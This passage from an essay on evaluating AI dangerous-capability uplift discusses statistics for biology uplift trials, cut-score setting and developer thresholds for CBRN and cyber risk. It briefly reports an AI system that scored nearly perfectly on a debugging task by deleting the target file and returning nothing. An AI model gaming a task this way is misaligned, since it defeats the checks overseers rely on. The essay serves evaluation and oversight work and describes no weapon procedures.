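Two replies appeared in 1982. David Rogosa and his colleagues argued that low reliability need not mean imprecision. If everyone gains about the same amount, true gains barely differ, so reliability is close to zero however precisely the tests measure each person's gain. Donald Zimmerman and Richard Williams objected to the assumptions behind the pessimistic examples, especially that both tests have equal variances. In the example, if the second test's standard deviation is twice the first's, the reliability rises from 0.33 to 0.55. If the variances stay equal but the correlation is 0.4, it rises to 0.67. Collins (1996), in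 *Is reliability obsolete?*, questioned whether the traditional idea of reliability is relevant to measuring change.

Cronbach and Furby's objection is still a good reason not to rank individuals by how much they gained, but it doesn't rule out measuring a group's average gain. Suppose each test has a measurement error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and people's true gains also have a standard deviation of 3 points. The variance of the observed gains is 9 + 9 + 9 = 27, of which 9 comes from differences in true gains, so the reliability is again 0.33. But the average gain of 100 people has a standard error of only √(27/100), or about half a point, so a true average gain of 5 points would be easy to detect.

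If everyone has the same true gain, the reliability falls to zero, yet the standard error shrinks to √(18/100), about 0.42 points, because true gains no longer vary. Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, called this a paradox for the measurement of change. In *Reassertion of the paradoxical power of tests of significance* (1976), they described the relation between reliability and the power to detect a group difference as continuous and negative, with zero reliability as the extreme case. This relation holds when reliability falls because gains become more uniform, but a noisier test lowers both reliability and power.

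A trial like that of Hong and colleagues observes each person under only one condition, so it doesn't calculate individual gains and can't identify the people whom the model helped most. That is a gap in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a few gifted users could gain a lot even if the average gain is small. For one exercise, the researchers checked whether biology experience, AI experience or nonverbal reasoning changed the models' effect. They found no sign that any did, but a trial of this size would detect only large differences.

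### Choosing tasks that can register a gain

A tester who wants to detect a gain needs tasks on which performance can improve. In 1966 Richard Cox and Julie Vargas compared ways of choosing test questions, including a simple index of sensitivity to teaching. The index is the share of students who answer a question correctly after the lessons minus the share who did so before. A question that goes from 30% to 70% scores 40 points, and one that goes from 92% to 96% scores 4. The usual index for ranking students, which compares strong and weak students on the same occasion, can favour quite different questions, much as in Meier's later study of attitudes to alcohol. The equivalent for an uplift trial is to pilot each task with and without a model and keep those on which the success rate changes.

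Choosing tasks this way makes a trial more sensitive but less representative. Suppose a harmful project has 20 stages, and the model makes five of them much easier but doesn't help with the other 15. A tester who includes only those five will measure a large gain, even though anyone who attempts the whole project will probably get stuck on one of the others.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, had the opposite problem. Ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model finished and one without it did. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with the model and three without. Laboratory analysis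 confirmed the intended product for three people with the model and two without.

Romero-Severson and colleagues cautiously describe these results as a hint of a gain, but the numbers are far too small to establish one. If the model had been useless, a first-attempt split at least this favourable to it would still have occurred by chance about one time in four. The staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the results partly reflect that help.

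Three of the five people in the control arm eventually succeeded, so the final gain could not have exceeded 40 percentage points. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks with high "resolution", by which they mean that almost nobody in the control arm can complete them. Such tasks avoid this ceiling effect but risk a floor effect, because nearly everyone may fail even with the model, as happened in Cambridge.

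They also suggest making an ordinary procedure harder through time limits, incomplete supplies or mislabelled samples. This could widen the gap between the arms, but the tester would then have to argue that real novices face the same handicaps. Otherwise the trial would measure how well the model helps people get around obstacles the tester invented.

More radically, Romero-Severson and colleagues think such trials should give up on statistical tests and aim for rich description instead, partly because nobody currently uses the trials to make a "go/no-go" decision. Watching people work can reveal problems that a success rate can't. For example, an earlier version of the AI system they tried kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. But a developer whose safeguards depend on a capability threshold does have to make a yes-or-no decision, and a trial with five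 people per arm can't support one.

### How many people a trial needs

Power is the chance that a trial will detect a gain of a given size if the gain exists. The usual approximation for the number of people in each arm is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84, so the first factor is about 7.85. To detect a rise from 5% to 20%, a trial needs 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.16) / 0.0225, or about 73 people per arm. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, it needs about 430 per arm. Cutting the gain to a third therefore multiplies the required number by about six. With equal variance the increase would be ninefold, but outcomes vary less when the success rate is 10% than when it is 20%.

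| Rise in success rate | Gain | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 25% | 20 points | 47 |
| 40% to 60% | 20 points | 95 |
| 2% to 4% | 2 points | about 1,140 |
| 58% to 60% | 2 points | about 9,500 |

Detecting a gain of a given number of points thus takes fewer participants near the floor than in the middle of the scale. This helps little in practice, because a very hard task usually leaves room for only a small gain in points. The approximation also somewhat underestimates the number of participants needed when only a few of them succeed.

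The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, split evenly between two arms and scored pass or fail, has 80% power to detect a rise in the pass rate from 5% to about 23%, but will usually miss a rise from 5% to 10%.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, on the grounds that weak evidence too often fails to hold up. At that level, detecting a rise from 5% to 20% requires about 124 people per arm instead of 73. False alarms become rarer, but a trial of the same size is more likely to miss a real gain, which may well be the worse mistake in a test of dangerous capabilities.

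### What the Cambridge trial found

Of the 77 people with access to the models, four completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Two more successes in the group with access would have given it the higher rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points for the difference and from 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about two and a half times what it would be without them.

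The researchers had expected quite different results. Pilot simulations suggested that 18.8% of participants would succeed without the models and 40.4% with them, a difference that about 75 people per arm would have been enough to detect. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Two of the three core exercises were much harder for novices than expected, while the third, growing cells, was easier.

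With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12% (an odds ratio of 2, where the odds are successes per failure), and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17% (an odds ratio of 3). To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, the trial would have needed about 320 people per arm, more than four times as many as took part.

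The results look better for the models when each exercise is considered separately. The success rates below come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary by Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial. The differences and ratios come from the full paper.

| Exercise | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
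| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 4.2 points | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 13.6 points | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | −2.8 points | 0.85 |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 6.3 points | 1.54 |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 7% | 10% | 3.8 points | 1.58 |

The models seem to have helped most with cell culture when measured by the difference in points, and most with RNA quantification when measured by the ratio. None of these differences is statistically significant in the full sample. Cell culture comes closest, with a P value of 0.059 on a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. People with the models also finished the cell culture exercise about six days earlier on average.

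Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded at cell culture with the models and 63% without (P = 0.025). This result is suggestive, but cell culture was one of several exercises, the P value was not corrected for testing them all, and the analysis excludes dropouts.

Hong and colleagues then divided the four exercises after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps. At 21 of these steps, a larger share of the assisted arm got that far; the exception was final success at cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17.) Partial progress is informative when hardly anyone finishes, because it shows whether people failed at the start or just before the end. But the 21 leads are weaker evidence than they sound, because the steps within an exercise build on one another and a few extra people who get started can put an arm ahead at many of them. In a statistical model of how far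 each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the exercise.

The researchers also fitted a model that combines all five exercises and allows for differences in skill. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a "typical" exercise by 1.42. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 86% probability that it is above 1. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. A "1.4-fold" gain cited from the trial therefore refers to a single exercise. Both estimates deserve less weight than the registered outcome, because the researchers turned to this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

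Given the trial's results, a modest benefit on individual exercises is likely, but the effect on the whole sequence remains largely uncertain. What a developer can conclude from such a null result depends on how large a gain its threshold requires.

The result surprised experts, since the same models beat specialists on written biology tests. Part of the reason seems to be that novices could not get the useful information from the models that they were capable of giving, or notice their errors. The models often gave wrong answers on the cloning exercise. Two in five people in the assisted arm never uploaded a picture, and both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did not clearly do better. More practised users might still have gained more, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst case.

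### How quickly a result ages

Two important models came out during the trial. The assisted arm got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session. The trial therefore estimates the effect of access to a changing set of models. This is reasonably close to real use, but nobody can attribute the result to any one model.

Some changes to a model during a study are harder to notice. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues found that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. The comparison between the arms remains fair if the provider updates the model for everyone at once, but it may not be fair if participants use different versions at the same time. The interviewees proposed that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length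 of a study, which only the developers can do.

Users also get better at using AI, so if a trial repeated six months later finds a larger gain, the increase might come from the users or from the model. Studies are also hard to compare because developers often publish too little detail for readers to tell whether participants had a day or a week. The practitioners did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, for commercial or security reasons.

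Repeating a trial for every new model is hardly feasible. The participants in Cambridge spent a total of more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and the results appeared six months after the last session. By then, all three companies had newer models. One interviewee proposed using phased product launches as a cheaper experiment, comparing customers who get a model early with those who get it late. This could measure gains in productivity, but few customers are trying to build weapons, and no developer should release a model to find out whether it helps people build them.

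Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running one or a few large trials to find out exactly where models help novices, then building a benchmark from those points to test later models. This would spread the cost of a trial over many models. But a benchmark without human participants gives only the model's score, and the developer would still have to decide how high a score is too high.

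## How does a test certify that a level has been reached?

Licensing examiners must decide what score is high enough to admit someone to a trade. For an electricians' exam, they first define the domain, the set of tasks a licensed electrician must be able to perform. They then describe the borderline candidate, who can only just do this work safely without supervision, and derive a cut score from that description. Next, they choose questions that cover the domain and separate people just above the borderline from people just below it. Finally, they pass or fail each applicant. In practice the middle steps overlap, because examiners usually need to look at some questions to set the cut score.

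*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that testers start with the decision that depends on the test, work out which threats matter to that decision and which capabilities those threats require, and set the threshold before building anything. The threshold should be practical to measure, correspond closely to the threat, and be clear enough for experts to agree from the results whether a model has exceeded it. This order is closer to the one examiners follow. AI testers often start from an existing benchmark and then look for a number to compare its score with, but disputes about the threshold do much more damage after the results are in than during the design.

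One example concerns software developers employed at critical infrastructure who might attack it from inside. A model reaches the threshold if it writes code that spreads through the network and causes damage in 10% of attempts. The tester can check this against the security products that the sites use. The threshold specifies a task, the conditions and a success rate, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone else would do.

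### Setting the cut with judges

The best-known method of setting a cut carries the name of William Angoff, an American psychometrician who described it in 1971 and credited the idea to his colleague Ledyard Tucker. People who know the trade imagine a group of borderline candidates and estimate, for each question, what share of them would answer correctly. Averaging one judge's estimates gives that judge's cut, and averaging the judges gives the panel's. Here is an invented panel with five questions:

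| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | 85% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 50% | 40% | 65% |
| Judge's cut | 70% | 60% | 80% |

The panel's cut is 70%, or 14 correct answers on a 20-question examination if these five questions are typical. But the judges' cuts have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the panel's average has a standard error of 10/√3, or about 5.8 points, which is more than one question in 20. Without Judge B the pass mark would be 15, and without Judge C it would be 13. Using twelve judges who disagreed as much would reduce the standard error to 2.9 points, but adding questions would not reduce the disagreement among judges.

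Panels usually discuss their estimates and revise them, which brings the numbers closer together. It is less clear that this makes the estimates more accurate, since some judges may defer to a confident colleague. If Judge B has a promising apprentice in mind and Judge C an experienced all-rounder, then 70% is a compromise between their two standards, and neither judge believes it is the right figure.

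The contrasting-groups method uses real people instead of imagined ones. Supervisors who know the candidates' work sort them into competent and not yet competent without seeing their test scores. Everyone then takes the test, and the examiners look for the pass mark that best reproduces the supervisors' verdicts. Suppose each group has 50 people:

| Pass mark out of 20 | Not competent but pass | Competent but fail | Total errors |
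|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| 13 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 14 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 15 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 16 | 1 | 19 | 20 |

A pass mark of 14 produces the fewest errors, but examiners who think passing an unsafe electrician is worse than failing a competent one would choose a higher mark. The method depends on the supervisors' verdicts being accurate.

Both methods are awkward to apply to AI. Experts on an Angoff panel would have to imagine a model that is only just able to help a novice build a weapon, then guess how it would answer each question. Judges of electricians can draw on their experience of training apprentices, but nobody has knowingly worked with a borderline model, and a model may miss an easy question and answer a hard one. To use contrasting groups, a tester would need evidence other than the test to identify one set of models known to be dangerous and another known not to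 be.

OpenAI used something a little like a panel to set preliminary cuts for three new tests of biological prediction, introduced in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company uses these tests to judge whether a model has reached its Critical level. It set the cuts after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that this was difficult. Astra scored 0.40 against a cut of 0.60 on one test, at best 0.45 against a cut of 0.75 on another, and also fell short on the third. OpenAI doesn't report how far apart the 14 experts were. With scores this far below the cuts, the disagreement may not matter yet, but it will when a model gets close.

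### Choosing questions near the cut

Psychometricians use item response theory to decide which questions tell them most about a candidate. The theory describes the chance of a correct answer as a curve that rises with ability:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the candidate's ability and b is the question's difficulty, defined as the ability at which the chance of success, P, is 50%. The steepness a measures how sharply the question separates abler from less able candidates. A question's information about ability is a² × P × (1 − P). This is greatest when P is 50%, because the curve is steepest there and a small difference in ability changes P the most.

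For a question with a = 1 and a candidate whose ability is exactly at the cut, the formula gives:

| Difficulty of the question | Chance of a correct answer | Information at the cut | Questions needed to equal one set at the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the cut | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1.5 units easier | 82% | 0.149 | 1.7 |
| 3 units easier | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |

A question three units harder than the cut is as uninformative as one three units easier, because nearly everyone near the cut will miss it. The standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty questions at the cut give a total information of 5 and a standard error of 0.45. If the tester spreads the 20 questions evenly over five difficulties, from three units below the cut to three above, the standard error at the cut rises to 0.63, and it would take about 39 such questions to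 get back to 0.45. The spread-out test measures very strong and very weak candidates better, so it is the better choice for ranking everybody. It is also better for watching a model approach the threshold, which may be why Gekker and colleagues recommend some tests within a margin of the critical level as well as at that level.

If every question is at the cut, a borderline candidate gets half of them right, so the pass mark is 10 out of 20. This is the same standard as 14 out of 20 on easier questions, though it looks more lenient. A percentage means little unless you know how hard the questions are.

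Jo and Wilson point out that nearly all AI evaluations score a model by the share of questions it answers correctly, which treats every question as equally informative. Under item response theory, two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates, depending on which questions they missed. A tester therefore can't apply a cutoff set on accuracy to ability estimates, or the reverse.

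A test with high reliability can still often misclassify candidates near the cut. For example, if a test's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and a reliability of 0.9, which most examiners would be happy with, the typical measurement error is 15 × √0.1, or 4.7 points. A candidate whose true score is three points below the cut will then pass about 26% of the time. Reliability also depends on who takes the test. If the same test, with the same measurement error, is given to a more uniform group whose scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, its reliability drops to 0.54, even though it is just as accurate for each candidate. The 4.7 points is an average, so the error at the cut may be larger if most of the questions are much too easy or too hard for candidates at that level.

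### How often does the test get it wrong?

Let a candidate's true rate be the share of all possible questions in the domain that she would answer correctly. On a test of 20 questions drawn at random, with a pass mark of 14, her chance of passing is the binomial sum

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) p^k (1 − p)^(20 − k), for k from 14 to 20

where p is her true rate. Someone with a true rate of 60% should fail but passes about a quarter of the time. Someone with a true rate of 80% should pass but fails about 9% of the time. Increasing the test to 100 questions, with the pass mark still at 70%, makes both errors much rarer:

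| True rate | Error | 20 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Passes | 25% | 2.5% |
| 65% | Passes | 42% | 17% |
| 80% | Fails | 9% | 0.6% |

Candidates close to the pass mark are still hard to classify, even with 100 questions. The choice of pass mark matters as much as the length of the test. If the examiners had dropped Judge C and set the pass mark at 13 out of 20, the candidate with a true rate of 60% would pass 42% of the time. If they had instead dropped Judge B and set it at 15, she would pass 13% of the time.

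True rates are known only in invented examples, so psychometricians often ask instead whether candidates would get the same verdict on two equivalent versions of a test. The probability of this, called decision consistency, is P² + (1 − P)² for a candidate who passes with probability P. The 60% candidate gets the same verdict twice 62.5% of the time with 20 questions and 95% of the time with 100, compared with 50% if a coin toss decided the verdict. But a test can give the same wrong verdict each time, for instance if an electricians' examination contains only theory and some people who know the theory can't wire a house. Consistency is also high when almost every candidate is far above the cut, even if the test often misclassifies the few who are near it.

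Robert Brennan and Michael Kane proposed an index of dependability for such tests in 1977. It resembles a reliability but takes the cut into account:

Φ(λ) = [σ²_p + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²_p + (μ − λ)² + σ²_Δ]

In this formula, λ is the cut, μ is the candidates' average true score, σ²_p is the variance of their true scores, and σ²_Δ is the variance of the measurement error. The error includes the luck of getting an easy or hard set of questions. When everyone answers the same questions, that luck doesn't affect their ranking, but it can move a whole group above or below the cut.

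Suppose true scores average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, so σ²_p is 0.01, and the error variance on 20 questions is also 0.01. With the cut at 70%, the index is 0.01/0.02, or 0.50. With the cut at 50%, it is 0.05/0.06, or 0.83. Keeping the cut at 70% but asking five times as many questions would also give 0.83. Lowering the cut raises the index without improving the test, because most candidates are then well above the cut and easier to classify.

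A developer who tests a single model has no group of candidates, so σ²_p drops out and dependability depends only on the distance from the cut and the measurement error. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model from Meta, includes a case where this distance is close to zero. On a 200-question molecular biology test made by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the median expert scored 33.0% and the model scored 32.7%, ±5.8 points. If that margin is a 95% confidence interval, a verdict that uses the expert score as the cut has a dependability of about 0.01. The report concludes that the model is roughly equivalent to the experts, and the result supports no stronger claim. The report's table also gives the expert score a margin of ±0.0, which ignores the possibility that another group of experts would have scored differently.

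All these calculations assume that errors are random and average out, but Jo and Wilson argue that some of a model's errors don't. Suppose a model's true rate is 74%, but the layout of the questions lowers its expected score by eight points. With a pass mark of 70%, it will fail about three times in four on 100 questions and almost every time on 1,000. Adding questions in the same layout therefore makes the wrong verdict more likely. Repeated runs have a similar limit. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological tasks for AI agents, ran each model ten times on every task. This shows how much a model's answers vary from run to run, but ten runs on 20 tasks are not equivalent to a test with 200 tasks.

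### Experts' scores as cut scores

Developers rarely convene judges to set the passing score for a biology test; they usually base it on the scores of experts who take the test. The best-known example is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in laboratory work. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select every true statement and no false ones. A random guess has one chance in 16 of being correct with four statements and about one in 1,000 with ten. According to OpenAI, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%.

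OpenAI uses this test and three others to judge whether a model has reached its High level in biology. It takes the cut for three of them from the 80th percentile of the experts, the score that four experts in five do not exceed. For the virology test it rounds a reported 78th percentile of 30.8% up to 31%. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, gives these results:

| Test | Questions | Source of the cut | Cut | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
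|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four as above the threshold and, as a precaution, treats Astra as High. It adds that laboratory studies might change this conclusion and that two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful.

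Astra scores so far above the cut on the virology test that the details hardly matter. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's previous flagship scored about 54% and outscored every individual expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio (2026) had already found the same for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 that April. In its own run of Astra, SecureBio excluded the questions the model refused to answer and got a score of 57.8%.

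Whether Astra passes the tacit-knowledge test depends on how its refusals are counted. It got 38 of the 60 questions right, and the adjustment adds the 16 that it refused or didn't fully answer. It would reach the cut of 48 if it could have answered ten of those 16 correctly. It probably could have, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, but the refused questions may well have been harder.

That cut is also a different kind from the other three. OpenAI took the experts' most common answer to each question, and this set of answers scored 80%. A group's most common answer is often better than a typical member's answer, so no single expert may have scored that high.

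Twelve people are also too few to locate an 80th percentile. Even if OpenAI had drawn its 12 scientists at random from all suitable ones, there would be a 7% chance that all of them were below the true 80th percentile (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). The chance would be 1.4% with 19 people and negligible with 36.

Testers also set different conditions for the experts. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. The ABC-Bench testers allowed five hours per task, paid $200 for each one finished, and checked screenshots to make sure nobody used AI. More time or better pay would probably have raised the experts' scores, and so raised the cut based on those scores.

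Experts often answer only questions from their own specialty, while the model answers all of them. This was true of the molecular biology test in the Meta report and, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), of SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Experts would probably score lower if they had to answer every question, so a threshold based on their scores within their specialty may be stricter than it looks.

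### What would link an expert's score to harm?

"Above the average expert" is a norm-referenced cut. It describes where a model stands among a group of people, and Glaser found that kind of information of little use to an instructor of bomber crews. If SecureBio had recruited weaker virologists, the average would have been lower and more models would have exceeded it, without any of them being more dangerous. A cut at the 80th percentile is stricter but still norm-referenced. The world-population scale that Romero and colleagues propose would make the comparison more stable, but we can't infer from the fact that one person in 10,000 can answer a question whether answering it helps anyone cause harm.

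The average virologist answers only 22.1% of the virology questions correctly, yet virologists do run experiments and solve problems in the laboratory. If the feared capability is that of an ordinary competent virologist, the contrasting-groups method would put the cut between the scores of virologists and those of non-virologists, so probably below 22.1%. OpenAI's cut of 31% would class about four in five virologists as not having reached the level.

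The right passing score could be lower than the expert average, but it could also be higher. A virologist has hands-on skill and can see what is in the dish, and a written test measures neither. A model that advises a novice may therefore need to score higher than a virologist to make up for what the novice lacks.

The case for using expert scores is stronger when the danger is that a model could replace an expert the team lacks. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a team that would otherwise need a rare specialist, so comparing the model with such specialists is part of the definition of the danger. But a specialist also notices when the team is asking the wrong questions, so a test of whether a model can replace her would have to cover that as well as answering questions.

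Testers could link scores to harm in at least two ways. They could give the virology test to people whose laboratory ability they have already observed, such as novices and professionals who attempted a harmless exercise like the one in Cambridge. If those who finished scored mostly above 15% and those who failed scored mostly below it, 15% would be a useful indicator of laboratory ability, at least for people. Testers could also run trials in which novices work with models of different strengths, and look for the models' test score above which novices begin to succeed. The Cambridge trial provides one data point, since few novices finished the core sequence even with models that beat specialists on written tests.

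OpenAI links its tests to the level through the hypothesis that one of the main obstacles for novices is practical laboratory knowledge that nobody writes down. OpenAI chose its four tests on that basis. The hypothesis is plausible, but it only justifies the subject of the questions. It gives no reason to set the threshold at 31% instead of 15% or 60%, so OpenAI's description of its thresholds as "indicative" is fair.

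Readers can at least judge a cutoff if they know where it came from. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard under which developers describe how they recruited the human participants, how they got them to do their best, and how the human test differed from the model's. The paper cites earlier findings that some developers claim a model is "above human average" without saying how expert those humans were.

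### Reading a level from a difficulty curve

Romero and colleagues suggest that a human baseline is more meaningful when one considers the difficulty of the questions behind it. A tester can also do without the baseline. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* explains how Irregular, an AI security firm formerly called Pattern Labs, does this. Its testers sort tasks into levels of difficulty, run the model several times on each task, and plot the success rate against the level. The curve usually starts near 100% on easy tasks, drops in the middle and ends near zero. The testers choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to that rate.

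Suppose a model has these success rates:

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98% | 85% | 40% | 12% | 1% |

A straight line between the success rates at levels 4 and 5 crosses 10% at about level 4.2. If the tester had chosen 50%, the same results would put the model at level 2.8. A rate as low as 10% makes sense when an attacker can try again, since 20 independent attempts at 10% each give an 88% chance of at least one success. It makes less sense when the first failure would alert the defenders.

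This method is criterion-referenced if the difficulty levels correspond to real-world tasks. Suppose a separate threat analysis shows that breaking into a well-defended company network takes level 4. A model at 4.2 can then do it some of the time, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any expert's score. Irregular separates the two tasks: one team tests the model to establish its level, and the study of threats establishes which level is worrying.

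The result then depends heavily on the difficulty labels. Some testers of cyberattack skills rate a challenge by how long the first human team took to solve it. Gekker and colleagues object that certain challenges take hours only because a computer has to try a huge number of keys, which takes patience but little skill. A model can also find an easier route than the designer intended. In one debugging task, the goal was to reproduce a file's contents, and an AI system got a nearly perfect score by deleting the file and returning nothing.

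The level can also depend on very few successes. If the 12% at level 4 represents three successes in 25 attempts, one fewer success would lower the rate to 8% and the model's level to about 3.9. For a dependable reading, a tester should put most of the tasks near the difficulty where the curve is likely to cross the chosen rate, for the same reason that examiners want questions near the cut.

If the tasks are too easy, the curve never crosses the line. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking known software flaws, even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried. From this score alone, a tester could say only that Astra's level is above the hardest task. OpenAI also suspects that memory inflated the result, because in one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different one it remembered. It therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that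 became public after Astra's training data ended.

### Combining several tests

Few threats depend on a single skill, so a developer needs a rule for combining results. Averaging them is risky. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a model succeeds at four of them 90% of the time and at the fifth 5% of the time. Its average of 73% would pass a 70% cutoff, but it will complete all five steps only about 3% of the time if the steps are independent. If the person using the model can do the fifth step herself, the chance of success rises to 66%. Licensing boards deal with the problem of averaging by requiring candidates to pass each part of an examination separately.

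Irregular's rule allows for more than one route to harm. Each route requires a set of capabilities, and a model poses the risk if it has every capability in at least one set. OpenAI's decision on Astra was looser, since it treated three results out of four as sufficient without saying that any particular one was necessary. That seems reasonable when all four tests measure much the same knowledge and the company wants to err on the side of caution. It would be a poor rule if the test on which the model fell below the threshold measured something an attacker needed.

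Anthropic classifies its models without a single cut score. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) judged "with some uncertainty" that the underlying model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reached the same verdict on a new model, because the new model had not improved on several weaknesses that had disqualified the earlier one from CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with a similar verdict on the next model, but complained that Anthropic should make clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. No report that participants had produced with the model's help scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and readers cannot tell whether a 5 would have changed the verdict.

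Anthropic can defend its approach by arguing that a rare specialist's judgement doesn't reduce to a score. A licensing examiner does something similar when failing a candidate for one dangerous mistake, whatever the total score, but the examiner knows before the examination which mistakes are disqualifying. McCaslin and colleagues similarly ask developers to state in advance which results would rule a capability in or out. Anthropic could do this without inventing a number if, before testing a model, it listed the disqualifying weaknesses and described what the model would have to do to show that it no longer has them.

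## What happens when both designs are applied to the same model?

Amazon used both designs when it tested one of its models before release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, though the group sizes in its results table add up to 531. 67 specialists then graded the plans, and nobody carried out any part of them.

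Amazon's test of the level set a threshold of at least 10% of the plans written with the model containing expert-level instruction, and all four domains met this threshold. But Amazon found a material gain over a search engine only for radiological plans. The lack of a material gain is most puzzling for chemical plans, because specialists rated 69% of them expert-level, compared with 68% of the radiological ones.

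### Amazon's tests of the level

| Domain | Assisted plans rated expert-level | Judged chance of delivering the weapon (required) | Judged chance of mass casualties (required) | Material gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not scored | No |

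Amazon set the threshold for expert-level plans at 10% after discussion with specialists. The biological and nuclear plans would not have met a 50% threshold. The specialists applied this scale only to plans written with the model, so we don't know how many unassisted plans would have earned the same rating. If unassisted chemical plans were nearly as good, that would explain the puzzling chemical results.

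Amazon also required that at least 70% of assisted plans involve some scientific or technical instruction from the model. A program checked for this by looking for keywords such as "procedure" and "gram", and pass rates were between 96% and 98%. A test this easy can hardly distinguish between models. A footnote to the results table applies the 70% threshold to the plans' reliability instead. The footnote must be wrong, because no domain's plans had more than a 23% chance of working, yet Amazon counts the radiological plans as reliable enough.

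The required chances of success come from records of past plots. Of 42 known radiological plots with an apparent intent to release material, three led to use, which gives a cut score of 7%. Of 387 chemical plots, 214 led to use, which gives 55%. The cut score is therefore lowest for the type of weapon that past plotters least often managed to use. If the radiological and chemical cut scores for delivery had been swapped, the radiological plans would have failed and the chemical plans would have passed.

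Tying a cutoff to real attacks is better than tying it to whichever experts took a test. It also provides a kind of no-model baseline, since most past attackers had no AI model to help them. But this method compares specialists' guesses about written plans with how often real plots led to an attack, and the guesses vary widely. Technical specialists put the biological plans' chance of causing mass casualties at 2.6%, while specialists in terrorist operations put it at 19.6%. Amazon used the lower figure, which is below the 4% cutoff. The average of the two, 11.1%, would have been above it.

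### Does Amazon's rule for a gain favour finding none?

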